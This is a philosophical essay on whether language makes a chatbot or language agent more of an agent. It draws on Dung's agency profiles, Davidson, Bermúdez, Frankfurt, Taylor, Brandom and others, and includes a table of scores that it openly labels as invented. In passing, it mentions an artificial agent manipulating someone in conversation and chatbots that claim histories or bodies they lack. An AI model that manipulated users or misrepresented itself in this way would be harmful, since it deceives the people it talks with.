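# Does linguistic competence make an artifact more of an agent?

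## What the claim says and what a degree of agency is

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely react or be moved. A person walking downhill is acting, unlike a stone rolling down the same hill. Philosophers have long connected this capacity with language, because a speaker can weigh reasons, make promises and explain her actions afterwards. Many of them count a being with language as more of an agent than one without it. Chatbots complicate this view because they clearly have language of some sort, but it is much less clear what else they have.

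In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024), two philosophers at the University of Kansas, write that almost everyone agrees that language of the kind today's chatbots have gives an entity a higher degree of agency than non-linguistic entities have. But they add that "the matter is complicated in the case of artifacts" (things that people made for a purpose). The complication they name is that a chatbot can discuss afterwards the reasons for what it did, but arguably lacks the internal architecture to reflect on those reasons as an adult human might.

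The "almost everyone" is open to some doubt. Symons and Abumusab cite no survey, and their footnote to the sentence refers to an overview by the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock of why some philosophers deny that animals act at all. The main argument there is that animals do not act for reasons, which bears on language only if whatever lacks language also lacks reasons. Symons and Abumusab do not deny that animals act, since they count animals as social agents without language. It seems fairest to read their sentence as a report of a common assumption.

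### Which competence, and which systems

"Linguistic competence" can mean two different things, which Kyle Mahowald and colleagues separate in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). Formal linguistic competence is mastery of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as reason, inform or plan. A system with only formal competence could write a grammatically flawless paragraph on how to cross a river but recommend a bridge that does not exist. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of that time had strong formal competence but uneven functional competence.

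If "language" means functional competence, the claim is close to true by definition, because functional competence already includes planning and reasoning, which most philosophers count as parts of agency. If it means formal competence, the claim has real content but no obvious support, since it is unclear why good grammar should make anything more of an agent. The version worth testing is an intermediate one, that mastery of linguistic form brings with it, promotes or reveals capacities that do belong to agency.

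This report also distinguishes three kinds of system. A language model is a program that engineers train to continue text. A chatbot, in the sense used here, is a language model set up to hold conversations, without tools to act outside them. A language agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or a body, so that its text leads to actions. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, illustrate the difference in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) with the example of buying a cinema ticket. The early versions of ChatGPT could only react to a prompt. An agent built on the later model GPT-4, asked to find and buy a ticket for a particular evening, might look up showtimes and reviews, consider the user's preferences and make the purchase, without a separate instruction for each step.

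The two systems may write equally good English, but a person reads one system's text and software executes the other's. In their 2026 update, Chai and Railton count coding agents and agents that operate a computer among the most commercially mature systems of the second kind. Much of what people still call a chatbot is therefore a language agent by this definition, so arguments about chatbots from 2023 or 2024 may not apply to it.

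### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Calling something an agent implies little about how anyone should treat it. Symons and Abumusab use the term "social agent" for something that responds to social norms and institutions and intervenes on its own in ways that affect how people deal with one another. An artificial social agent, in their examples, might manipulate someone in conversation or compete in a market. A moral agent is one that others can justifiably hold responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is anything to which others can have obligations.

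Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use the example of a bear stealing food from campers to distinguish agents, moral agents and moral patients. The bear is an agent because it behaves purposefully and responds to its surroundings. It is not a moral agent, since nobody sensibly blames it for theft, but it is a moral patient, since it would be wrong to torture it for fun. They also suggest that a future machine with no consciousness might be a limited kind of moral agent without being a moral patient, if it could weigh moral considerations across many new cases. They offer this as a possibility worth exploring and concede that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject it.

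In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests, without committing himself, that more agency may bring more moral status. The dominant view ties moral status to sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, but several recent authors are sympathetic to the idea that some form of agency could suffice without it. Dung asks which form that would be. He argues that a system must have goals in a minimal sense to have interests grounded in agency, but that this is not enough for moral status, because those interests may not matter to the system in a morally relevant way. A capacity for long-term planning would create long-term interests, which might bear on whether it is wrong to destroy the system. The most promising candidate is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them.

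Symons and Abumusab suspect that chatbots lack this ability. They also hold that recognising a chatbot as an agent does not commit anyone to giving it the moral standing of a human being, or to praising and blaming it. Someone can therefore accept that linguistic competence makes a chatbot more of an agent without owing it anything.

### Thresholds and degrees

The word "higher" in the claim presupposes that agency comes in degrees, but much of analytic philosophy has proceeded as if it did not. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 founded the standard view, on which agency depends on intention. Longin (2020) sets out Davidson's version in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. On this version, behaviour is an action only if the agent does it intentionally and for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Symons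 and Abumusab use the term "threshold view" for accounts like this, which set fixed conditions that a thing either meets or fails.

Threshold views tend to deny outright that artifacts are agents. According to Symons and Abumusab, Kenneth Himma holds that an agent must be able to have intentional mental states that directly cause what it does. On this view, that capacity seems to presuppose consciousness, so an AI system could be an agent only if it were first conscious. Philip Brey holds that actions depend on intentions and on capacities for rational thought. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they lack consciousness, though Symons and Abumusab say she shifts between making this claim about moral agency and making it about agency in general.

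If a view like Himma's is correct, language cannot make a system slightly more of an agent. It either supplies one of the missing conditions for agency or makes no difference. A chatbot that isn't an agent because it lacks consciousness, for example, doesn't become more of one by talking well.

In one of their two objections, Symons and Abumusab ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants are agents. A young child or a chimpanzee may grab a toy because it wants to play with it, while barely understanding the consequences. That looks like intentional action without much rationality. An account that requires a high degree of rationality would also exclude some people with cognitive disabilities who clearly act on intentions.

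The other argument for degrees of agency is that they are useful. Suppose a Tesla on autopilot has an accident. An investigator can't divide the blame between the driver and the developers without knowing which decisions the software made, and Symons and Abumusab argue that this requires treating the car as an agent of some kind and to some degree. The car's capacities are also uneven. Its anti-lock braking system releases and reapplies the brakes faster than any human could, so in that narrow respect it exceeds human agency. Yet the same car may be very bad at following the unwritten rules for letting an ambulance through, which differ between Lisbon and San Francisco. A yes-or-no notion of agency can't capture this unevenness.

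A defender of thresholds has decent replies to both. Infants and bonobos count against a particular threshold set too high, and the remedy may be to lower it, for instance by counting their simple beliefs and desires as enough. As for the Tesla, the investigator needs a record of which component controlled what, and when. She can have a full record while denying that the car is an agent. Symons and Abumusab foresee roughly this kind of retreat, in which one treats the artifact as an agent merely because it is convenient, and they object that its agency would then depend on an observer's ascription. But the facts needed to assign blame are facts about control, which do not depend on an observer. Symons and Abumusab also allow that thresholds make sense for moral responsibility, since an agent either is or is not responsible.

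The defender can add that the threshold is useful. Longin credits Davidson's account with drawing a clear line between intentional action and behaviour that has only a material cause. Engineers who draw no such line end up with very broad lists of agents. The list in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, for example, includes worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries.

It is also doubtful that anyone avoids thresholds altogether. Symons and Abumusab favour an alternative, minimal agency, which requires only that an agent be a distinct individual that regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to some norm. Longin presents these conditions as necessary and sufficient, which makes this a threshold view too, with a threshold low enough for a single cell to meet. He objects that every AI system meets these conditions and none meets Davidson's, so neither standard can distinguish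 a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. He proposes a scale with intermediate steps between minimal agency and Davidson's standard.

The sensible position is probably that agency has a low threshold and comes in degrees above it, much as an exam can have both a pass mark and grades. The claim that language brings a higher degree of agency then makes sense, but some systems may still fall below the threshold. Formosa and colleagues set a threshold low enough for a bacterium to meet, yet conclude that current AI systems don't meet it because of how engineers build and train them. If they are right, a chatbot has no agency for language to increase.

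### Five dimensions

"Degree" suggests a single scale, like temperature. Dung replaces it with five, and calls a system's position on all of them its agency profile.

A system is minimally goal-directed when it keeps seeking out or maintaining certain states across many situations, so that ascribing goals to it helps to predict what it does. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't continually seek or maintain any state. Dung thinks that sufficiently complex language models do qualify, with accurate text prediction as their goal. To be highly goal-directed, a system must also represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and choose on that basis, whereas a system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to bring good results.

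Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's intentional intervention. An animal starts moving by itself, while ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it. Highly autonomous systems also rely more on what they have learned than on what their designers or genes built in. Cats are an example, since they acquire new preferences over their lives.

The third dimension, efficacy, is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's mediation. Dung holds that a language model without additions lacks even minimal efficacy, because it produces only text, which a human has to read and act on. He accepts that someone with locked-in syndrome who can move only their eyes, and uses them to communicate, also lacks efficacy, though that person scores high on every other dimension.

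Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal. Its minimal form is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning the system has learned to do things that are useful only for what they make possible later. Dung expects this of all mammals and of systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over a whole episode. A chatbot that cannot carry knowledge from one dialogue into the next is badly limited in how far ahead it can plan.

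The last dimension, which Dung calls intentionality, is acting for reasons. He holds that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. Beliefs here are structured informational states that the system can combine with different motives and correct in light of new evidence. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons. Humans have this capacity, and perhaps intelligent animals do.

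The four dimensions after goal-directedness all presuppose a minimum of it, and Dung requires that minimum for a system to count as an agent. The four are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system can be high on any of them and low on the rest. None of the five dimensions presupposes consciousness.

None of them is language, either. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook condenses properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers have linked to agency into eight dimensions, none of which is language. Chai and Railton list seven basic capacities and mention communication only afterwards, among the extras that more sophisticated agents have. So on all three lists, if language makes a system more of an agent, it does so mainly through something else, such as better planning or the ability to reflect on reasons.

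Dung's measure may undervalue language in one respect, because it does not count effects that pass through a person. Symons and Abumusab hold that a chatbot's environment is social and conversational, and that it acts there by conversing, which changes friendships, purchases and political opinions. Which view is right depends on whether persuading someone is already doing something in the world or only asking the other person to do it. When humans persuade each other, we usually count it as doing something. Anyone who applies the same standard to machines will credit a talking system with some efficacy for its talk alone, and will find the claim about language easier to accept.

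### Whether profiles can be ranked

Each system has five scores, one for each dimension of agency. According to Dung, system A is more of an agent than system B, without qualification, if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this relation dominance. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require weighing the dimensions against each other, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

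A dog and a chatbot are such a pair. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 5, are invented. Dung assigns no numbers, and nobody has measured these.

| Invented scores | Dog | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 4 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 1 |
| Planning | 1 | 3 |
| Acting for reasons | 2 | 3 |
| Total, equal weights | 14 | 9 |
| Total, planning and reasons weighted threefold | 20 | 21 |

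The dog scores higher on the first three dimensions and the chatbot on the last two, so neither scores higher on all five. One can still rank them by adding up the scores, and with equal weights the dog wins 14 to 9. But someone who thinks that planning and acting for reasons are central to agency may give those two triple weight. The dog then scores 4 + 4 + 3 + (3 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 20 and the chatbot scores 1 + 1 + 1 + (3 × 3) + (3 × 3) = 21, so the chatbot ranks higher.

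If *w* is the weight on planning and reasons, the dog scores 11 + 3*w* and the chatbot scores 3 + 6*w*. The scores are equal when *w* = 8/3, or about 2.7. No fact about the dog or the chatbot determines whether the weight should be above or below that value.

The result is just as sensitive to the scores. Dung holds that a language model without additions lacks autonomy and efficacy altogether. If we change both scores from 1 to 0, the chatbot's total drops to 19 under the threefold weights, and the dog is ahead again. The choice of dimensions matters too. Crook's list includes embodiment, on which a dog does well and a chatbot does not, so including it favors the dog. A deeper worry is that the numbers may only express an order (more autonomous, less autonomous), in which case adding them makes no sense under any weights.

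Chai and Railton conclude that levels of agency beyond the most basic form are hard to place on one scale, and that it is better to speak of agents with different profiles. Crook charts such profiles for an AI system, a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot, using scores he labels as purely illustrative. The AI system is a program that recommends videos, and he rates it high on goal-directedness even though it cannot converse.

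This is fairly damaging to the claim about language, at least if the claim means that any entity with language is more of an agent than any entity without it. For that to be true, the entity with language would have to dominate the other in every pair, or everyone would have to accept the same weights, and neither condition is met. This leaves a more modest claim about what language adds to a given system.

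A hypothetical delivery robot scores 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, in the same order as in the table. Engineers add a language model that breaks a spoken order down into steps and checks them against one another, and the scores become 3, 2, 3, 3, 1. The robot with language dominates the robot without it, whatever weights one prefers. A within-system comparison like this, of the same system with and without language, also makes it easier to isolate what language contributes. In a cross-system comparison, such as between a dog and a chatbot, the systems differ in body, memory, ways of learning and origin, so even an agreed difference in their agency would be little evidence of what language contributed. Most of those differences are absent between the two versions of the robot.

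This comparison is safer, though not foolproof. If the engineers also make the robot wait for a spoken order before every trip, its autonomy may fall from 2 to 1 while its planning improves, and then neither version dominates the other. A language model also adds a great deal of information about the world from its training text, so a robot may plan better because of the model's information about kitchens. A careful test would have to separate the effect of this information from the effect of language. The comparison is impossible for a pure chatbot, because removing its language leaves no system to compare. Turning a chatbot into a language agent adds tools without changing its language, so the added efficacy is not evidence of what language does.

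### Four readings of "raises"

The claim that language raises a system's degree of agency can mean four things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

On the constitutive reading, having language is part of being a fuller agent. If acting for reasons requires representing them as reasons, and only a language allows that, then a being without language lacks part of agency, however cleverly it behaves. The evidence here is mainly philosophical argument. Experiments cannot settle what agency consists in, but they can cast doubt on an answer, for example by revealing an animal that seems to weigh its reasons and has no words for them.

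On the causal reading, language helps a system plan, control itself or reach its goals. Language might then be replaceable, and a system that managed equally well without it would be no less of an agent. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give language to a child, an adult or a robot, or take it away. For the reasons above, experiments that compare the same system with and without language deserve the most weight.

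What a system says may also be evidence of how much of an agent it is. On this evidential reading, talk could reveal agency without adding any. Dung lists explicit verbal reasoning among the possible signs that an AI system acts for reasons, together with evidence from methods that track its internal representations. The pairing is important because, as Symons and Abumusab discuss, the reason a chatbot states after the fact may not be the operative reason, the factor that produced its behavior. If tests show that the two regularly differ, fluent self-explanation is poor evidence of agency, though language might still be improving the system's plans.

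On the attributive reading, the claim is that people treat a system that talks as more of an agent. Studies of human judgement can establish this, ideally by showing people the same machine talking and silent, but they establish nothing about the machine itself. Dung sets such attributions aside because they depend to a significant degree on superficial features, such as a robot's appearance. Symons and Abumusab also deny that users' opinions determine whether a chatbot is an agent, and they point out that developers strengthen the impression by having chatbots say "I", mention histories they do not have and pretend to have bodies. They begin from the agreement of almost everyone that a thing that speaks has more agency, but if speech makes people see more agency than there is, this agreement is weak evidence.

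## Philosophical arguments that language makes a fuller agent

If widespread agreement is weak evidence, the claim that language makes a fuller agent needs an argument. Philosophers have linked language to reason, belief, reflection, values, accountability, and better memory and planning. Nearly all of them had humans and other animals in mind, so they assumed that a speaker has what any speaking human has, such as desires and a history of dealing with the world. An artifact that speaks may lack these.

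### Speech as a sign of reason

The oldest argument is in Part V of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637). Descartes imagined machines that looked like human bodies and copied our actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests for telling them from real people. The first is speech. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it, but it could never rearrange its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. The second is action. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, revealing that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and had no understanding.

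Both tests rest on the same argument:

1. A machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular response.
2. No machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to respond suitably in every conversation and every situation in life.
3. Reason can do this, because it is a general instrument that works in all kinds of situations.
4. So anything that responds suitably in every conversation and every situation has reason.

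Descartes then applied the tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but they don't show that they are thinking what they say, whereas people born deaf invent their own signs to make themselves understood. He concluded that animals have no reason at all. In a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More, he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

Descartes treats speech as a sign of reason, not a source of it. On his view, a person who lost the power of speech would lose a way of showing reason but keep the reason itself. His argument therefore belongs to the evidential reading and does not support the idea that adding language to something makes it more of an agent.

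Descartes's argument now works poorly as a test for artifacts. It assumes that a machine needs a particular arrangement for each response, but a language model answers questions on almost any subject with a single network, and its engineers did not build a separate part for each reply. This makes the premise hard to keep, and without it flexible speech no longer rules out mere mechanism. The argument also cannot show that such a machine has reason, because it gets from speech to reason only by assuming that machines cannot converse. A talking artifact would count as a reasoning being only if nothing without reason could speak so flexibly, which people now dispute. Descartes also required success in action, so a chatbot that can discuss anything but do nothing would pass at most half of his test.

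### Belief and the concept of belief

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only a creature with language has beliefs and desires. His standard for action requires both, so on his view a creature without language does not act at all.

In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Roskies reconstructs the core of the argument, which concerns propositional attitudes (states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so).

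1. Whatever has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Whatever has the concept of belief has language, meaning that it can speak and understand the speech of others.
4. So whatever has propositional attitudes has language.

The argument is valid, and few people would dispute its first premise. The premise that belief requires the concept of belief is stranger. Davidson (2004), in the posthumous essay collection *Problems of Rationality*, defends it with the example of someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and is surprised to find none. To be surprised, he must recognise a difference between what he believed and what is the case. Davidson holds that a creature that doesn't grasp this difference has no beliefs, because having a belief requires understanding that it could be false. On his view, when an earthworm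 eats poison, the poison merely triggers its eating, and the worm has not mistaken it for food. He also holds that nobody can have just one belief. Even wondering whether one is looking at a black snake requires believing that snakes are animals, that they have no feet, and much else.

Davidson links the concept of belief to language through a process he calls triangulation. Two creatures respond to the same object and to each other, and by communicating they arrive at the idea of a shared world that either could be wrong about. The two controversial premises in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) are that thought requires the concept of objectivity, and that this concept requires linguistic communication with at least one other creature.

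Roskies objects that "the concept of belief" is ambiguous, and that the argument fails on any reading of it. In a demanding sense, having the concept requires the ability to attribute false beliefs to other people. Most developmental psychologists think children can't do this until they are about four. But children of two and three already say that they want the green monkey or think the ball is under the bed, and hardly anyone doubts that they have desires and beliefs. If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, as some researchers report, then the concept does not require language. Roskies concedes that those infants may have something less than full beliefs.

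In an undemanding sense, having the concept of belief only means grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson named surprise as the mark of this. Roskies cites an experiment in which the psychologist Karen Wynn put one toy and then another behind a screen while five-month-old infants watched. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy, which seems to be surprise without language. Roskies also rejects an intermediate reading, on which a believer must be able to attribute mental states to itself and others. She concludes that the premises of Davidson's argument are all true only if "having the concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

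The evidence from infants is not quite decisive, because Davidson could say that they only discriminate between an expected and an unexpected scene. He distinguished having a concept from merely responding differently to different things, since otherwise sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. But if no behaviour of a creature without speech can count as real surprise, then surprise is no longer an independent test, and the link between belief and language depends on triangulation alone. Roskies points out that nothing in triangulation seems to require speech. Two people carrying a table through a doorway respond to the same object and to each other, and they can do it in silence.

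Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, is also unconvinced by the argument from the concept of belief. He takes Davidson's other arguments more seriously, including those based on how beliefs depend on one another, but concludes that none of them prevents animals from having simple thoughts. Part of the difficulty is that our vocabulary is too rich for such thoughts. In an example Davidson took from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat up a maple, and nothing settles whether the dog thinks the cat is in the maple or merely in the tree. Glock thinks this makes our description of the dog's thought awkward but not false.

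Davidson may never have meant to deny thought to animals. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as arguing only that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks. If so, his argument, like Descartes's, is about evidence of thought.

Davidson also discussed artifacts in two essays from 1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*. He saw no reason in principle why an artifact could not think and act. He thought that neither its origin nor its material matters, and wrote that discovering Daniel Dennett to be made of silicon chips would not change his opinion of Dennett's mental powers. But he denied that good conversation is enough. He considered Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person and must say which is which. The interrogator can tell that the computer's sentences are good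 English, but not whether the computer connects them with anything. A programmer may have supplied all the connections between words and things, in which case the words have a meaning but the computer doesn't mean anything by them.

Davidson set three conditions for an artifact to think. It must have learned by interacting causally with the world, so that its use of the word "dog" derives from encounters with dogs. To have any belief or desire, it must also have many others. A computer that gives the departure time of a flight from Turin to London doesn't know that time unless it also knows what a flight is, and a computer that plays chess must want to win, or at least understand winning. Finally, it must be enough like a person for people to interpret it. He left open how fully an artifact must meet each condition, and thought it best to treat the capacity for thought as a matter of degree,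 as in a growing child.

For Davidson, linguistic competence does not establish that an artifact has any beliefs, so that premise remains doubtful. A language model trained only on text has a great deal of information, but its use of the word "dog" derives from other people's encounters with dogs. A robot that learned to speak while handling objects would better meet Davidson's conditions, even if its grammar were worse.

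### Thinking about one's own thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez gives animals most of what Davidson withholds. In *Thinking without Words* (2003) he argues that animals and infants have beliefs and desires, and that some of them choose an action because of what they expect it to bring about. What they cannot do is think about their own thoughts. His argument proceeds by elimination:

1. To reflect on a thought, a thinker must hold it in mind as an object and see what supports it and what follows from it.
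2. This requires something that carries the thought, that is consciously accessible, and whose structure makes those logical relations visible.
3. Mental images and maps are accessible but do not show logical relations. If the brain has an internal code, the code may have the right structure, but it is not consciously accessible.
4. Sentences of a public language are both accessible and structured, and nothing else is.
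5. So only a thinker with language can reflect on its thoughts.

An animal may therefore abandon a belief when acting on it fails, but it cannot ask whether its evidence was good. It may also have conflicting desires, but it cannot wish that it lacked one of them. If Bermúdez is right, language is necessary for reflecting on one's reasons and revising them, which Leonard Dung puts at the top of his fifth dimension. This is the best support I know of in this literature for the constitutive reading, so it should be examined closely.

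Bermúdez's argument by elimination depends on a complete list of candidates. In some experiments monkeys decline a difficult trial and take a smaller, certain reward, and some psychologists take this to mean that the monkeys monitor their own knowledge. Bermúdez can reply that a monkey may respond to a feeling of uncertainty without thinking about a belief. But the list also looks incomplete for artifacts. A planning program can store its goals and assumptions in a table, check them against one another and delete the ones that conflict. The table is neither a picture nor a sentence of English, and the program has full access to it. Language may therefore be necessary for reflection in an animal with a brain like ours but not in a machine.

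A language model that writes out its reasoning produces the kind of sentences Bermúdez describes, and it can review them. His argument applies only if those sentences carry the model's own thoughts, so that finding a flaw in one changes what the model does next. If conscious access is essential, the model must also be conscious, and its command of language does not settle whether it is.

### Wanting and judging one's desires

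In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt made one kind of reflection central to being a person. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. The important ones are second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean, and feels defeated when he acts on the craving instead. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and puts animals and very young children in the same class.

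Frankfurt's definitions require a desire with another desire as its object, but they do not mention language. If Bermúdez is right, only a being with language can have such a desire, but Frankfurt's account does not include that premise. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all of Frankfurt's account and still allow that a creature without language might struggle against its own craving.

Language is not sufficient either. Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, and such a person could also describe his addiction in excellent prose while remaining indifferent to it. Symons and Abumusab similarly described the chatbots of their time as able to answer impressively and flexibly but unable to modify their goals or rethink the purposes of their actions. An artifact could fluently say that it would rather be less eager to please without meeting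 Frankfurt's conditions. It would need to have desires, and also desires about those desires that can affect which ones it acts on.

Frankfurt thought that wantons also act. In "The Problem of Action" (1978) he compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. Only the first spider guides its own movements, and he thought the two spiders illustrate the same contrast that we draw between human actions and things that merely happen to us. On his account, then, agency does not require language, and the fuller agency of persons requires it only if someone else's argument for that requirement succeeds.

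Gary Watson raised a well-known difficulty in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person any better than the craving does. Watson answered that people also have values, meaning judgements about what is worth wanting.

Charles Taylor's "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) starts from Frankfurt and gives language an essential role. Taylor calls it weak evaluation when someone chooses between a holiday in the north and one in the south by simply asking which they would enjoy more. In strong evaluation, people judge the desires themselves as noble or base, brave or cowardly. A person may refuse to act on spite, for example, because it is petty, even if acting on it would be safe and enjoyable.

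Taylor argues that a full human agent makes strong evaluations, which need contrasts such as brave and cowardly, and that only someone with a language of worth can draw these contrasts. He adds that finding the right words for a desire can change it. For example, a man who eats too many desserts may see this as a loss of dignity or as simply trading later health for pleasure now, and the description he accepts affects how he feels about the next dessert. On this view, language partly constitutes an agent's motives as well as describing them.

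Taylor's argument is weakest in the step from drawing contrasts to having words for them. People often feel that an act would be shameful well before they can say why, and some who never find the words have firmer standards than others who often talk about honour. Taylor allows for inarticulate feelings that words later clarify. If so, a sense of worth can precede the language for it, and language adds precision and the possibility of argument, which is substantial but less than Taylor's conclusion requires.

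Chatbots learned the vocabulary of courage and pettiness from human writing and can apply it to almost any case. On Taylor's argument, this makes them fuller agents only if they also have motives to which the words apply, and if calling a motive petty weakens it. They may have no such motives, unlike the man with the dessert, who has a craving before he looks for a way to describe it.

### Answering for what one does

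Robert Brandom treats the question as one about social practice rather than the mind. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he compares a person who says "that's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sound whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it does not grasp that calling a thing red commits the speaker to its being coloured and rules out its being green. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on such a commitment, which others may challenge and the speaker must then defend or withdraw.

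He treats action in a parallel way. A woman who opens her umbrella because nothing else will keep her dry has undertaken a practical commitment, and a companion can object that the umbrella has a hole in it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act intentionally, in the full sense, is to undertake a commitment for which others can ask reasons.
2. Only a participant in a practice of giving and asking for reasons can undertake such a commitment.
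3. That practice depends on assertions, because reasons and the claims they support both take the form of assertions.
4. So only a being with language acts intentionally in the full sense.

Much depends on the words "in the full sense". Children already throw food on purpose when their parents start asking them for reasons, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn to answer for their actions without acting first. Brandom can accept that infants and animals behave purposefully, and he allows us to explain their behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, though he regards this as derivative of the practice among speakers. With that concession, his argument no longer makes language necessary for every kind of agency. It identifies a kind that exists only among beings who hold one another to account, which plausibly includes promising and asserting.

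The argument applies to an artifact only if the system itself undertakes the commitment, rather than its user or the company that runs it. The system would have to keep track of what it had committed itself to and act accordingly, and other participants would have to be able to hold it to those commitments. Producing a reason on request is not enough, since a parrot with a larger repertoire could do that too.

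### Words as tools

Andy Clark and Daniel Dennett argue that language helps to produce fuller agency, rather than defining it. Their argument starts from how limited human memory and attention are. A written list preserves an intention until tomorrow, and a label makes it possible to treat a complicated thing as one item. A plan put into words allows several people to coordinate, or one person to stop deciding the same thing every morning. Clark's "Magic Words" (1998) gives the example of writing an academic paper. The writer puts fragments on a page, rereads them, notices connections and rearranges them, and so develops an argument too complex for anyone to hold in their head. Clark also thinks that putting thoughts into words turns them into stable objects for further thought, which is close to Bermúdez's conclusion, though Clark reaches it by a more practical route.

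Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) describes a sequence of four designs. Darwinian creatures have behaviour that natural selection has fixed. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat those that bring a reward. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad one before it kills them. Gregorian creatures also adopt tools from their culture, the most important of which are words. Each design adds to what a creature can plan, and only the last includes language. Dennett thinks language adds an enormous amount, and even wonders whether minds with and without it are alike enough to both be called minds.

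This is a causal claim that can be tested, and later experiments on children, adults and animals bear on it. But other tools can provide some of the same benefit, since a map or a row of pebbles also extends memory. The benefit also depends on the limits of the tool's user. A warehouse robot with a perfect record of every shelf gains little from a shopping list. Language can make an artifact more of an agent in this way only if the words relieve one of the artifact's limitations and influence its own actions. A language agent that writes a plan and then follows it meets both conditions more easily than a chatbot that gives advice to someone else.

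### Acting for reasons without language

Several philosophers deny that agency requires language, including Glock and Helen Steward, both cited by Symons and Abumusab. In "Animal Agency" (2009), Steward proposes four marks of an agent, none of which is language: it can move its body, it has some kind of subjective point of view, it has at least rudimentary states such as wanting, and some of what its body does is up to it. Her account doesn't support treating most artifacts as agents, however. A dog easily meets all four conditions, but a chatbot has no body to move and may have no point of view.

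Glock goes further and argues, in "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009), that animals act in the light of reasons. He treats reasons as facts rather than states of mind. When we ask why someone took an umbrella, for example, the natural answer is that it was raining, which is a fact about the weather. Animals can respond to such facts, though they would struggle to cite beliefs in their own defence. A chimpanzee that fetches a stone because there are nuts to crack acts in the light of that fact, whether or not it can state it.

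Brandom would deny that responding to a fact amounts to treating it as a reason, and Dung requires reflection on reasons, which would also exclude the chimpanzee unless it can reflect without words. The disagreement is partly about how much acting for reasons requires. Yet Glock's weaker notion distinguishes the chimpanzee from a falling stone and from an animal that performs a fixed routine whatever the circumstances, so it describes a real form of acting for reasons, even if people have a richer one.

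Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement-learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Some also use a model of their environment to search ahead, and he holds that these systems may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

Searching ahead can let a robot adapt to a change without first failing repeatedly. Suppose a robot has learned that the left corridor is the quickest way to its charger, then detects a closed door there. If it has learned only a value for each turn, it may keep turning left until repeated failure lowers the value of that turn. A robot with a model of the corridors can work out that the left one is now blocked, that the right one is longer but open, and that its battery will last, so it turns right the first time. The closed door explains this choice much as rain explains why someone takes an umbrella,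 even though the robot uses no sentences in making it. In Dennett's terms, the robot is a Popperian creature but not a Gregorian one.

The robot does not evaluate whether reaching the charger is worth doing, so it would fail Taylor's test and probably Frankfurt's. But the chimpanzee might fail them too, and so might a tired adult walking to the fridge. Butlin claims only that these systems can act for reasons in some form. If he is right, artifacts, like animals, can have this part of agency without language.

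### How far the authors agree

Only Davidson and Brandom make language necessary for something like agency itself. Davidson's argument depends on a premise about belief that critics have weakened, and Brandom's covers intentional action only in a sense that excludes much of what animals and infants do. Bermúdez and Taylor require language only for higher forms of agency, which are reflection for Bermúdez and strong evaluation for Taylor. Clark and Dennett say that language adds to agency by giving agents better means. Descartes treats language as a sign of reason, and Frankfurt's account of agency does not require it.

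Glock, Steward and Butlin deny that agency requires language, but none of their arguments gives a reason to deny that language adds to it. It is hard to find anyone who thinks that a human who never had a language would be just as much of an agent. The near-universal agreement that Symons and Abumusab report is therefore believable if it is only agreement that language makes humans more of an agent.

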